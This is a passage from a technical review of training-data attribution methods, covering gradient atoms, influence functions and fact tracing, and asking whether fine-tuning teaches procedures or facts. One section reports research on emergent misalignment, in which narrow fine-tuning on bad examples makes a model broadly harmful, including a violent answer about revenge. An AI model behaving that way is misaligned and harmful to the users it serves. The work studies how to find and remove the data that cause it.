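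The fourth step measures whether an atom's examples really have something in common. Rosser took the 20 examples in which the atom was most active, went back to their full gradients and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. The average is the atom's coherence:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{20 \cdot 19} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

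The fifth step reverses the projection, turning an atom back into a change to the 2.2 million adapter weights. Adding or subtracting that change should strengthen or weaken whatever the atom stands for. At this scale, the first four steps took only about 25 minutes in total.

### The most coherent groups

Five atoms had a coherence above 0.5. Rosser read the top 20 examples of each and described them as follows:

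| Description | Coherence | Active examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with one-word or numeric answers | 0.725 | 139 |
| Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| Yes/no and true/false questions | 0.647 | 156 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| Sorting into several categories | 0.614 | 176 |

The library example helps to interpret these numbers. There each gradient was a shared part s plus a private part pᵢ, so the similarity of any two is

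$$\frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2 + |p|^2}$$

The shared and private parts had the same length, which gives a coherence of 0.5. A coherence of 0.725 means that about 73 percent of the squared length of a typical gradient is shared and the rest is private. The shared part is about 1.6 times as long as the private one, whereas at a coherence of 0.1 it is a third as long. These are shares of the gradient, not of what the model learns, and real gradients don't split so neatly into shared and private parts.

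Rosser summarises the result as "task types, not topics". The less coherent atoms mostly support this. Three atoms are about grammar correction and five are about code. Bulleted lists and numbered lists each have their own atom, and two atoms represent replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction lacks one. But the atom ranked 15th consists of answers about science and mathematics, so it is defined partly by topic.

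The descriptions also come from reading a small number of examples, without a count of how many fit. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a count for a similar method. The researchers sorted instruction data into four clusters by gradient, inspected 400 examples, and found that 328 (82 percent) matched the main category of their cluster. However, they chose the categories after looking at the clusters, and one category, database queries and web page code, is as much a subject as a kind of task.

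Most of Rosser's atoms have no such clear meaning. Only 43 of the 500 had a coherence above 0.1, and Rosser regards the majority as noise or overly broad mixtures. The five atoms in the table have 705 active examples between them, counting repeats, or at most 14 percent of the dataset, so they describe its most uniform part. For four of them, the examples also have very short answers, so brevity may be part of what those examples share.

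### Changing behaviour with an atom

If an atom is more than a statistical pattern, changing the weights along it should change the model's behaviour. Rosser tested this with five atoms. Because dictionary learning assigns signs arbitrarily, Rosser changed the weights in both directions along each atom, with five step sizes in each direction. Rosser used 100 test questions for each atom, of which about 60 invited the relevant behaviour and the rest were neutral. A simple pattern-matching program checked the responses. For example, it counted a bulleted list if at least two lines began with a bullet.

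| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes or no | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent is strong evidence that this atom controls the behaviour, because damage to the model would be unlikely to produce well-formed lists. The increases of 1 and 5 points are weaker evidence, because they are the best results from ten settings, measured on only 100 questions.

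The decreases are also hard to interpret, because a large enough change in almost any direction might stop a model from answering yes or no. At the largest steps along the yes/no atom, the model's responses became incoherent. Rosser compared the changed models only with the unchanged one, so the results don't show how much a random change of the same size would have reduced the behaviour. Rosser suggests that suppressing a behaviour is easier than strengthening it because suppression only requires disrupting one pathway, while strengthening requires overcoming many alternatives.

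Coherence was a poor guide to these effects. The bulleted-list atom had by far the largest increase but one of the two lowest coherence scores, so the 457 atoms with coherence below 0.1 may still contain things the model learned.

All five behaviours concern the form of a response. Rosser didn't steer with the trivia atom or test whether any atom could add or remove a fact. The steering results show that fine-tuning examples contain usable directions for task types, but not whether similar directions exist for facts.

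### Why single facts could hardly appear

Rosser takes the groups as consistent with models mainly extracting procedures, but the method could hardly have found facts even if they were there. The coherence formula averages over pairs of examples, and a fact that appears in only one example has no second example to pair with. Dictionary learning has the same bias because it had only one atom for every ten examples, and an atom used for only one example does little to reduce the total error. In the library example, a search for repeated directions would find "reply with a year" but miss the individual opening years.

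The projection makes this worse. The shared direction in that example is 100 times as steep as any private one, so dividing by the square root of the curvature shrinks it tenfold relative to them. If all the private directions remained, the similarity of two questions would fall from 0.5 to about 0.01, and the group would be almost undetectable. It can be detected only if the projection has already discarded most of the private directions. Rosser kept the 50 steepest directions per thin matrix, out of an average of about 16,000. The coherence score then uses the raw gradients, in which Rosser says the steep directions dominate.

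Work by Merullo and colleagues suggests that individual facts often lie in the flat directions, some more than others. When they removed the flat components, accuracy on common relations, such as the largest city of a country, hardly changed, while accuracy on the CEOs of companies fell by 78 percent relative to the original model. So where information lies may depend more on how common it is than on whether it is factual. They edited feed-forward layers in a pretrained model, so the pattern may not hold for a small attention adapter.

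The trivia atom fits this account. Its examples are full of facts, yet it has the highest coherence of all. The top 50 also include atoms for naming an example of something, for answers that name a single person or thing, for science and mathematics answers, and for general knowledge. The trivia examples presumably share the instruction to give a short answer, and the particular answers belong to the private 27 percent. Gemma probably knew many of the answers already, which would leave even less factual content in the gradients. An experiment with invented facts could test this.

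Sindlinger and colleagues raise a related problem for influence studies. A training example can score highly because it shares a feature with the query that tends to accompany the feature of interest, rather than the feature of interest itself. Groups of gradients have the same problem. Yes/no questions all require a judgement, but their responses also start with one of a few words, and we can't tell from high coherence alone which of these similarities produced it.

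The location of the adapter is another reason for caution, because many researchers believe factual recall depends largely on the feed-forward layers, which Rosser left frozen. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) compares adapters trained to hold the contents of documents. Adapters on the attention layers alone were consistently the weakest, scoring 0.02 to 0.09 lower than those on the feed-forward layers on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. That gap is substantial, since the feed-forward adapters scored only 0.207 and 0.231 on the two datasets when the model had to answer without the text. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not consistently improve scores.

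An attention adapter still affects the feed-forward layers, because it changes the signals that enter them. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) reports that 58.4 percent of the measured effect of adapters attached to the query, key and value matrices passed through feed-forward blocks. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses adapters on the query and value matrices to insert single facts, with up to eight passes over the training data for each update. So Rosser's adapter could probably have learned some facts, but it was a poor place to look for them, particularly if each fact appeared only once.

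Rosser also cites Ruis and colleagues as showing that fine-tuning mainly teaches procedures. But they traced answers to pretraining documents and left the fine-tuning data out of their scores, so their results make Rosser's interpretation more plausible without being evidence about what fine-tuning teaches.

### What other groupings contain

The idea of grouping examples by gradient is older than *Gradient Atoms*, and the earlier version didn't separate procedures from facts. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn in discrete units, which they called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. They assumed that the k-th most useful quantum helps with a fraction of training examples

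$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha + 1)}$$

and that a model learns it after seeing some threshold number of examples that use it. With D training examples and a threshold of τ, the model learns every quantum for which D pₖ is at least τ. A common fact therefore comes before a rare procedure, as in the library example.

To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model, with 19 million non-embedding weights, had predicted correctly and confidently. They computed a gradient for each token and used the gradients to sort the tokens into 400 clusters. In most clusters, the examples involved predicting the same token, usually for a recognisable reason. One of the more abstract clusters involved continuing a numerical sequence, and its examples required many different numbers. The clusters are a poor test of how facts behave, because a model this small presumably knows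 few facts, and selecting tokens it predicts confidently would exclude most facts that it doesn't know.

Michaud and colleagues also checked whether cluster sizes fell off as their theory predicted. They expected an exponent of about -1.08 and measured -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They describe the clustering method as neither very principled nor scalable, and they think it is unrealistic to assume, as the method does, that each token depends on a single quantum.

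*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies a related method to the Pythia models, grouping tokens by how the model responds when those tokens get more weight in the data. It reports 510 interpretable clusters, including sentence boundaries, prepositions, mathematical notation and code syntax. These are regularities of form that recur throughout a corpus, so one would expect a search for recurring patterns to find them.

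More recent work on fine-tuning gives mixed support to the claim that the groups are task types. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) clustered the LoRA gradients of examples from four datasets covering finance, children's stories, code and mathematics. Before clustering, they compared 500 pairs of sentences and found little correlation between similarity in meaning and similarity in gradients.

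They then found seven clusters, some of which contained examples from more than one dataset. The typical words of one were "function", "return", "price" and "calculate", a mixture of code and finance. Another combined prime numbers and matrices with loops and arrays. But two others look like topics. The typical words of one were "stock", "market", "tax" and "loan", and the other contained stories about characters called Lily and Tom. Each topic came from its own dataset, with its own style of question and answer, so the clusters can't show whether the examples were grouped by subject or by style.

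The clusters were still useful. Sridharan and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each cluster and used a small classifier to choose an adapter for each new question. On a mixed test, Llama-2-7B scored 59.1 percent with this method, compared with 53.3 percent with clusters based on meaning, 48.1 percent with a single adapter for all the data, and 38.3 percent with random groups. The gradient-based clusters therefore capture something that matters for learning, even if "task type" describes it too narrowly.

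Rosser also cites *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which used gradient clusters to separate mathematics solutions written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper reports an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 98.7 percent. The task was the same throughout. The two models may solve problems in different ways, but they also differ in wording and layout, and the clusters could reflect either or both. The result shows that gradients can group examples very reliably by a property other than the task or the topic.

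### How mathematics and code examples help each other

Another way to test whether fine-tuning teaches something more general than the content of its examples is to see whether examples from one field help in another. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples and 75,000 coding examples. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each example raised the probability of correct answers on two tests, one of word problems and one of short Python programs.

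Examples from the same field helped most, but some from the other field also had high scores. Among the mathematics examples, those with symbols such as an unknown x helped most with code, and university-level problems in formal notation helped more than conversational school problems. This may be because the two fields share procedures for handling symbols, or because models learn from the notation itself, which looks more like code.

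In a second experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and code, whereas easy coding problems helped most with code. They replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, keeping the dataset the same size, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 10 to 20 percent on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 33.8 to 35.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

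The doubling of accuracy on AIME24 amounts to three more problems solved. The opposite change, to easier mathematics and harder code, also raised AIME24 accuracy, to 13 percent, but lowered the coding score to 30 percent. With a 14-billion-weight model, the recommended mixture raised AIME24 accuracy from 20 to 23 percent and barely changed the coding score. The retraining results give some support to the influence scores, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

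Kou and colleagues also estimated the influence of individual tokens in the 100 most influential examples for each field. In mathematics, the top tokens were mostly connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In code, they were headings, markers around code blocks, and syntax. These tokens reflect how a solution proceeds rather than its particular numbers or program, so procedure seems to have more influence than content.

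But this method also favours features that many examples share. Each query was the average of 100 correct answers. In the library example, averaging 100 gradients leaves the shared part at full length and shrinks the part that differs to a tenth. "Therefore" occurs in many solutions and a given number in few, so averaging favours connecting words regardless of what the model has learned. Kou and colleagues measured influence through the feed-forward layers, so the focus on form is less likely to be only a result of looking at attention. However, both fields consist largely of procedures, and the study didn't test factual recall, so it can't compare procedures with facts.

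### A dataset in which facts recur as often as tasks

A fair comparison would repeat each fact as often as each task type. It could combine each of 50 invented libraries, all with invented opening years, with each of 50 kinds of task that require knowing the year. Writing every combination in two ways would give 5,000 examples, as many as Rosser used, with each fact and each task type appearing in 100 of them.

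The prompt must not reveal the year the library opened, because the model could then copy it. This rules out tasks such as correcting the grammar of a sentence that contains the year. Suitable tasks include writing the year in words, saying whether the library opened before 1900, working out how old it was in 2000, and saying whether it opened before another library.

If each gradient consisted of a task part, a fact part and a part unique to that example, all of equal length and at right angles, two examples with the same task would have a similarity of one third, as would two examples about the same library. A search for groups would then have no built-in bias toward tasks. To measure the outcome, one could take the top 20 examples of each atom and calculate what percentage share a task and what percentage share a library. Each would be about 2 percent by chance.

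Gradients for the same fact may not be so similar in practice. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the gradients of related facts to explain why editing one fact in a model often fails to update others that depend on it. Edits spread better between facts with more similar gradients, with a correlation as high as 0.85. But the similarity was high even between a statement and its negation, and close to zero between the same fact in English and in Chinese. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also uses gradient similarity, to measure how strongly facts are tied together.

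It was also high between questions that had the same answer. After an edit that changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, a model might reply "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The test would therefore need several libraries with the same opening year. If an atom's examples share a year but not a library, the atom represents an answer rather than a fact. The test would also need to leave some tasks out of training for each library, to check whether the model can use the library's opening year in those tasks. Without this check, finding no groups based on facts could just mean that the model hadn't learned the facts, or had learned them separately for each task.

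Researchers should repeat the analysis with an adapter that covers the feed-forward layers as well as attention, and with more than 50 directions per matrix. They should also compute gradients at several points during training, because examples produce little gradient for things the model has already learned. If tasks still formed more coherent groups than facts, that would support the hypothesis much better than the present results do. If facts formed equally coherent groups, the task types in *Gradient Atoms* would mostly reflect how instruction datasets repeat tasks but seldom repeat facts.

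## Whether attribution methods find the data that taught a fact or a rule

Tracing answers and grouping examples both point to a difference between procedures and facts, but both rely on gradients, so the difference might come from the measuring tool instead of the model. Checking this requires cases where researchers already know which training texts taught a model a particular fact or rule, so they can see whether the tool ranks those texts highly.

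### Fact tracing and saturation

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) defined fact tracing as the task of finding the training examples that taught a model to assert a particular fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a model whose pretraining data included Wikipedia, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. Then they traced facts that the model had got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, because it had probably learned those facts from the fine-tuning sentences that stated them.

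In one test, attribution methods ranked the sentences that state a fact together with up to 300 others. Each method's score was its mean reciprocal rank, the average over facts of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first sentence that states the fact. BM25, which only counts shared words, scored 0.78, higher than TracIn, which compares gradients and scored 0.62 at best.

TracIn did better than BM25, reversing the earlier result, when Akyürek and colleagues used invented facts. They made up numbered entities and wrote the numbers sometimes in Arabic and sometimes in Roman numerals, so that matching words would help less. Of TracIn's top ten sentences, 99.5 percent stated the fact, compared with 52 percent of BM25's.

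The invented facts also removed a problem that Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. If a model already predicts a fact well, the sentences that state it produce almost no loss and therefore almost no gradient, so a gradient method can fail to find them. mT5 had seen Wikipedia in pretraining and may have been close to knowing many of the real facts before fine-tuning.

### Stating a fact and changing an answer

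Chang and colleagues scaled fact tracing up to pretraining. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens, and used TrackStar to trace 5,415 facts. They searched all of C4 in one experiment and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, labeled with the facts each one states, in another.

They first checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. Because C4 has no labels, they used a second language model to judge its passages, and that model was wrong about 12 percent of the time. In the other test, which they call tail-patching, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

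| Passages searched | Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 50% | 0.90 |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 85% | 0.83 |
| All of C4 | TrackStar | 52% | 2.11 |

BM25 is better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that change the model's answer. Even the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points.

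Both results can hold because a passage can make an answer more likely without stating it. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", and TrackStar's top passage for this is about another Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. That passage could strengthen an association between the first name and Ethiopia, which would be enough for a good guess. Similarly, the top passage for a Dutch writer's native language says that the writer was born in Amsterdam. But a passage that does state the fact may have little effect on the model's answer if the model has already learned it.

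The tail-patching test favours gradient methods to some extent, because the similarity between two gradients predicts how a training step on one text will affect the other. That can't be the whole explanation, since a gradient method without two of TrackStar's steps, the Hessian correction and the scaling of all gradients to the same length, raised the probability by only 0.04 points in C4. The test shows which passages would change the trained model's answer. If the model learned a fact early in training, the passages that taught it may have no further effect by the end, so neither test identifies the source with certainty.

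Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, one billion and eight billion weights. The passages that TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on passages that state facts. Even for the largest model, though, many of the top passages did not state the fact. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, almost 40 percent of the top passages stated the fact, and about another 40 percent contained only part of it, such as one of the names.

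Without one of TrackStar's corrections, the top passages for many facts merely resembled the question template, such as "is located in the following country". Chang and colleagues therefore reduced the weight of about 1,000 gradient components that the test questions had in common. This raised the share of facts with a supporting Wikipedia sentence in the top ten from 41 to 50 percent. In the library example, the correction would shrink the shared direction, "reply with a year", so that each library's opening year stands out. Someone looking for the source of a procedure would want to keep that direction. A version tuned to find facts is therefore poorly suited to finding task types, which an untuned version favours.

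### Planted facts and planted rules

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution on facts and rules they had invented, so they knew which documents taught each one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on made-up functions and rules for sorting objects. Each function always returns the same value, which the model has to memorise much like a fact. One of the rules sends vehicles to one queue or another depending on whether they have stalled. The model had to apply the rules to objects it hadn't seen, so they are small procedures.

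Each function or rule appeared in N differently worded documents, and Yu and colleagues measured what fraction of those documents each method ranked in its top N. With 50 functions to learn, EK-FAC found 70 percent of the right documents when each function had one document, and 45 percent when each had 50. TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90 percent to less than 10. For the sorting rules, no gradient method found more than 32 percent. BM25 did well on both, but every invented function had a unique name and every rule had its own set of words, which gave BM25 an advantage it wouldn't have with real procedures.

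Some of the difficulty of tracing procedures therefore comes from the attribution method. The model had learned both the functions and the rules from known documents, but EK-FAC found the sources of the functions more easily. Repetition also made sources harder to find, which matters because common procedures are, almost by definition, repeated in many documents.

Yu and colleagues found out why by scoring each token separately. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The usual loss is -log p. Yu and colleagues compared it with the negative log-odds, -log(p / (1 - p)), and the two gradients are related by

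$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The usual gradient points in the same direction but is multiplied by 1 - p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. A token predicted with a probability of 0.5 keeps half its weight, and one predicted with a probability of 0.99 keeps a hundredth, which is saturation at the level of a single token. In a document that teaches a fact, the trained model may predict the token containing the answer with great confidence, so that token contributes very little. The usual score then averages over the whole document, and the irrelevant tokens outweigh the answer.

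Using the log-odds gradient while counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. One hard case had 50 documents per function and misleading documents worded like the question. There, a simple gradient comparison found 1 percent of the correct documents with the usual loss, 35 percent with log-odds alone, 30 percent when only the top ten tokens counted, and all of them with both changes. The log-odds gradient also helped on the real facts in the benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues, where Yu and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining.

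The factor 1 - p may partly explain why solutions to different arithmetic problems have similar influence scores in the study by Ruis and colleagues. When a model works through (7 - 4) * 7, it is presumably almost certain that 3 follows "7 - 4 =", but less certain how to word the steps. The wording would then dominate the gradient of the solution, and the numbers, which differ between problems, would contribute little. In a short factual answer, by contrast, the fact makes up much of the text. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the information content of the whole solution, but this doesn't change the relative weight of its tokens.

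This objection doesn't explain why documents worded quite differently from the solutions, such as the JavaScript function for slopes, rank high. Repeating the analysis with the log-odds gradient would show how much of the correlation between questions remains.

### Taking a grammar rule or a fact out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on pretraining without planting facts in the data. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained, to confirm that the first model had learned the property from the removed sentences. Finally, they tested whether influence methods applied to the first model ranked those sentences highly.

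The test items covered four grammar rules. Reflexive pronouns must match their subject, so "The boy hurt himself" is correct and "The boy hurt herself" is not. Words such as "anymore" need a negative or similar context. "Few" can follow "there are", as in "There are few cars", but "all" can't. In questions such as "Which girls ran?", "which" can't be separated from its noun. A model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

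For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used relations between two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer above all the alternatives in three different phrasings, which almost never happens by chance. For each fact the full model knew, they removed all sentences containing both names from the training data. Earlier retraining work had found that this suppresses facts only partly, so they also removed sentences with just one of the names, unless that name was very common.

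The models were GPT-2-type models with up to 356 million weights. The largest model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, used 5.6 billion tokens, and the Wikipedia model used 4.8 billion. The last column gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, taking the best result from three influence methods.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Top 10 with the property |
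|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "There are few/all" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Removal reduced accuracy on three of the four rules to about chance or below, while factual accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 points. The full Wikipedia model knew 659 of the 3,221 facts tested. The retrained model lost 261 of them, or 40 percent, but partly offset that loss by correctly answering 158 others that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of these gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from the corpus, the model might correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

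The model still answered correctly for the other 60 percent of known facts, although the corpus no longer contained a sentence that visibly linked the two names. It might have guessed these answers from the names or from related facts, or the search for alternative names might have missed some sentences. Either way, a model can answer a factual question correctly without having read a sentence that states the answer, so closed-book accuracy is a less pure measure of stored facts than it seems.

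Sindlinger and colleagues traced only the items that the full model got right and the retrained model got wrong. They ranked the training sentences by a difference,

$$\Delta I(d) = I(d, q^{+}) - I(d, q^{-})$$

where q⁺ is the correct sentence and q⁻ the incorrect one. A sentence about boys might help the model predict both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the subtraction cancels that common effect. Outside such an experiment, there is usually no matching wrong sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked almost as well for facts and for two of the rules, but much worse for reflexives and for words like "anymore".

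The method reached 86 percent precision on the rule that the model still learned best after the filtered sentences were removed from its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences and that the rule is easy to learn. The result also shows that a method can be good at finding sentences with a property even when the model could have learned most of the rule without them.

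Comparing the 86 percent for a rule with the 35 percent for facts isn't quite fair, because a method has many more correct sentences to find for a common grammatical construction than for a fact. For some facts, as few as ten sentences in the whole corpus contained both names. Sindlinger and colleagues mixed each fact's sentences with five million others, so a precision of 35 percent is far better than chance.

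The results for rules could also come from methods that detect words rather than grammar. In the largest model, 96 percent of the retrieved sentences with a reflexive contained the same pronoun as the test sentence, such as "himself". For the "there are" sentences, 89 percent had the same quantifier. BM25 achieved a perfect score on reflexives by matching the pronoun.

### Texts that teach without containing the rule or fact

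Sentences without the target property weren't necessarily errors. For "The boy hurt himself", K-FAC might rank "The boy hurt his knee" highly because it links a boy with a masculine pronoun, even though it has no reflexive. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19 percent contained both. Most of the rest expressed the relation without either name or with a different answer, as in a sentence about another country's capital.

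Mentions of one name could teach the model that Paris is a likely answer to questions about cities, much as Chang and colleagues suggest for their partial matches. But some of these mentions probably rank high because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, as TrackStar does. This scaling gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text, and about 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

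Testing whether such indirect evidence matters requires removing it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, using small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain it, then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences. Accuracy fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, and the result held for every phenomenon in all five models they tried.

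Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing evidence selected for a different phenomenon. Sentences that shared the most words with the test items had less effect, so word matching doesn't explain the result. Direct evidence made up at most 34 percent of the 60,000 top-ranked sentences for any phenomenon, and under 19 percent for 14 of them.

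For grammar, influence functions find data that matter even when the data don't contain the rule. If Dai and colleagues had counted only sentences with the phenomenon as correct, the method would have appeared to fail on most of its best results. However, the largest losses came mostly from phenomena that the models had learned poorly, which were the easiest to disturb. Accuracy on one of them was only 31 percent before any data were removed.

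A similar test for facts would remove the influential sentences that contain only one of the two names. Sindlinger and colleagues removed some of these together with the sentences that contain both, so their results can't separate the two effects.

### Why facts seem easy to trace in one study and hard in another

Sindlinger and colleagues found facts harder to trace than most grammar rules. But Ruis and colleagues found the answers to factual questions among the top documents 55 and 30 percent of the time in their two models, compared with 7.4 and zero percent for reasoning questions. The findings are compatible because the researchers counted different things.

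Ruis and colleagues counted a fact as found if any of the top 500 documents, each 512 tokens long, contained the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues counted how many of the top ten sentences contained both names. A fact with three such sentences in its top ten would count as found under the first measure and score 30 percent under the second. TrackStar found a supporting passage in the top ten for about half of the facts, which is close to the results of Ruis and colleagues.

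The difference for procedures is larger. For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues searched for the results of the calculation, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues searched for sentences that follow the rule. A comparable search for reasoning would look for documents that demonstrate the method. Ruis and colleagues found such documents in the top 100 for 36 of the 40 slope questions they traced, counting both models, so by that standard slopes are no harder to trace than facts.

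Grammar rules are also unusual among procedures because they often depend on a few particular words, which makes the sentences that follow them easy to identify. Pages that teach subtraction have no such simple marker. Sindlinger and colleagues traced grammar rules, which is encouraging for the study of procedures, but their result doesn't show that the same methods would find the training data that taught a model arithmetic.

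The low precision for facts could also partly reflect the model's small size. Chang and colleagues found that larger models rely more on passages that state facts. If they are right, a model with 356 million weights will rely more on loose associations when it answers factual questions.

### Faults of the scores themselves

Dai and colleagues note that an influence score isn't a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without a sentence, because real networks don't meet the assumptions behind the influence formula. The score may be close to the actual effect for a rare fact but far from it for a widely taught procedure.

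Random variation between training runs is another difficulty. Two runs on the same data can differ in which obscure facts they learn. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so some of the 261 lost facts and 158 gained ones may be unrelated to the removed sentences. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each retrained model from the same initial weights as the original and giving it the data in the same order. They also removed sentences in groups of 60,000, which captures joint effects that scores for single sentences can miss.

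Rankings can also depend on how the scores are calculated. Sindlinger and colleagues compared ways of computing the same kind of score on a small set of test items. K-FAC and EK-FAC gave almost identical rankings, with correlations of at least 0.97. But a scheme that Grosse and colleagues had proposed for handling many queries at once had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the alternatives. Its precision was still within six points of the best scheme's, so methods can find similar numbers of relevant sentences even when much of their rankings differ.

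Other researchers report similar problems. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes DATE-LM, a benchmark that compares attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. No method was best at all three tasks. If a study uses a single method to compare facts with procedures, any difference it finds may therefore reflect how well the method suits each.

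### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

If a query consists of one particular completion, its wording inevitably affects the ranking. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the completion with a concept. They represent the concept as a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The activation f_v(q) measures how strongly the model's internal state points in that direction when it processes a text q. The influence of a training document d on the concept is

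$$I_v(d) = \nabla f_v(q)^{\top} H^{-1} g_d$$

which is the ordinary formula with the gradient of the concept's activation in place of the gradient of the query's loss.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Each of their datasets was half bad examples and half harmless ones. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned the model again. On all four datasets, this reduced the misalignment more than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions.

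One test question was about how to take revenge on someone. The model's violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept-based version identified examples about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories. This supports the suspicion that ordinary scores reflect incidental content in the answer.

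A much faster approximation measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, without computing gradients. For 1,000 examples it took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 5 percent of a real instruction dataset that this method rated safest, the model scored as well on following instructions as one trained on all the data and behaved badly less often. But the method sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were unlike the test questions, as with wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

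Kowal and colleagues traced an evil persona rather than a procedure or a fact. A researcher could adapt their method by finding one direction for calculating a slope and another for the height of Everest, then comparing the documents that influence each. This would remove much of the effect of wording and layout, but it would also assume part of the answer. A researcher who defines a direction from many slope problems has already chosen what those problems have in common, so documents that teach the general method would rank highly even if the model solved each problem by recalling stored results.

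## Pretraining with the facts removed or with procedures added

Retraining a model on altered data shows what the data cause, without relying on influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for one grammar rule or one set of facts at a time. Other researchers have gone further, removing most of the names from a whole corpus or adding text that contains no facts. If models learn procedures and facts separately, removing names should damage recall and little else, and adding text without facts should improve skills that don't need recall.

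### Replacing names with placeholders

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a name-recognition program to replace the names in their training text with placeholders. A sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes something like "PERSON74 was born in GPE12", where GPE stands for a country, city or state. Each name keeps the same placeholder within a document, but not across documents. A model can still learn that people are born in places, and it can follow PERSON74 through a story, but it can't connect Obama with Hawaii.

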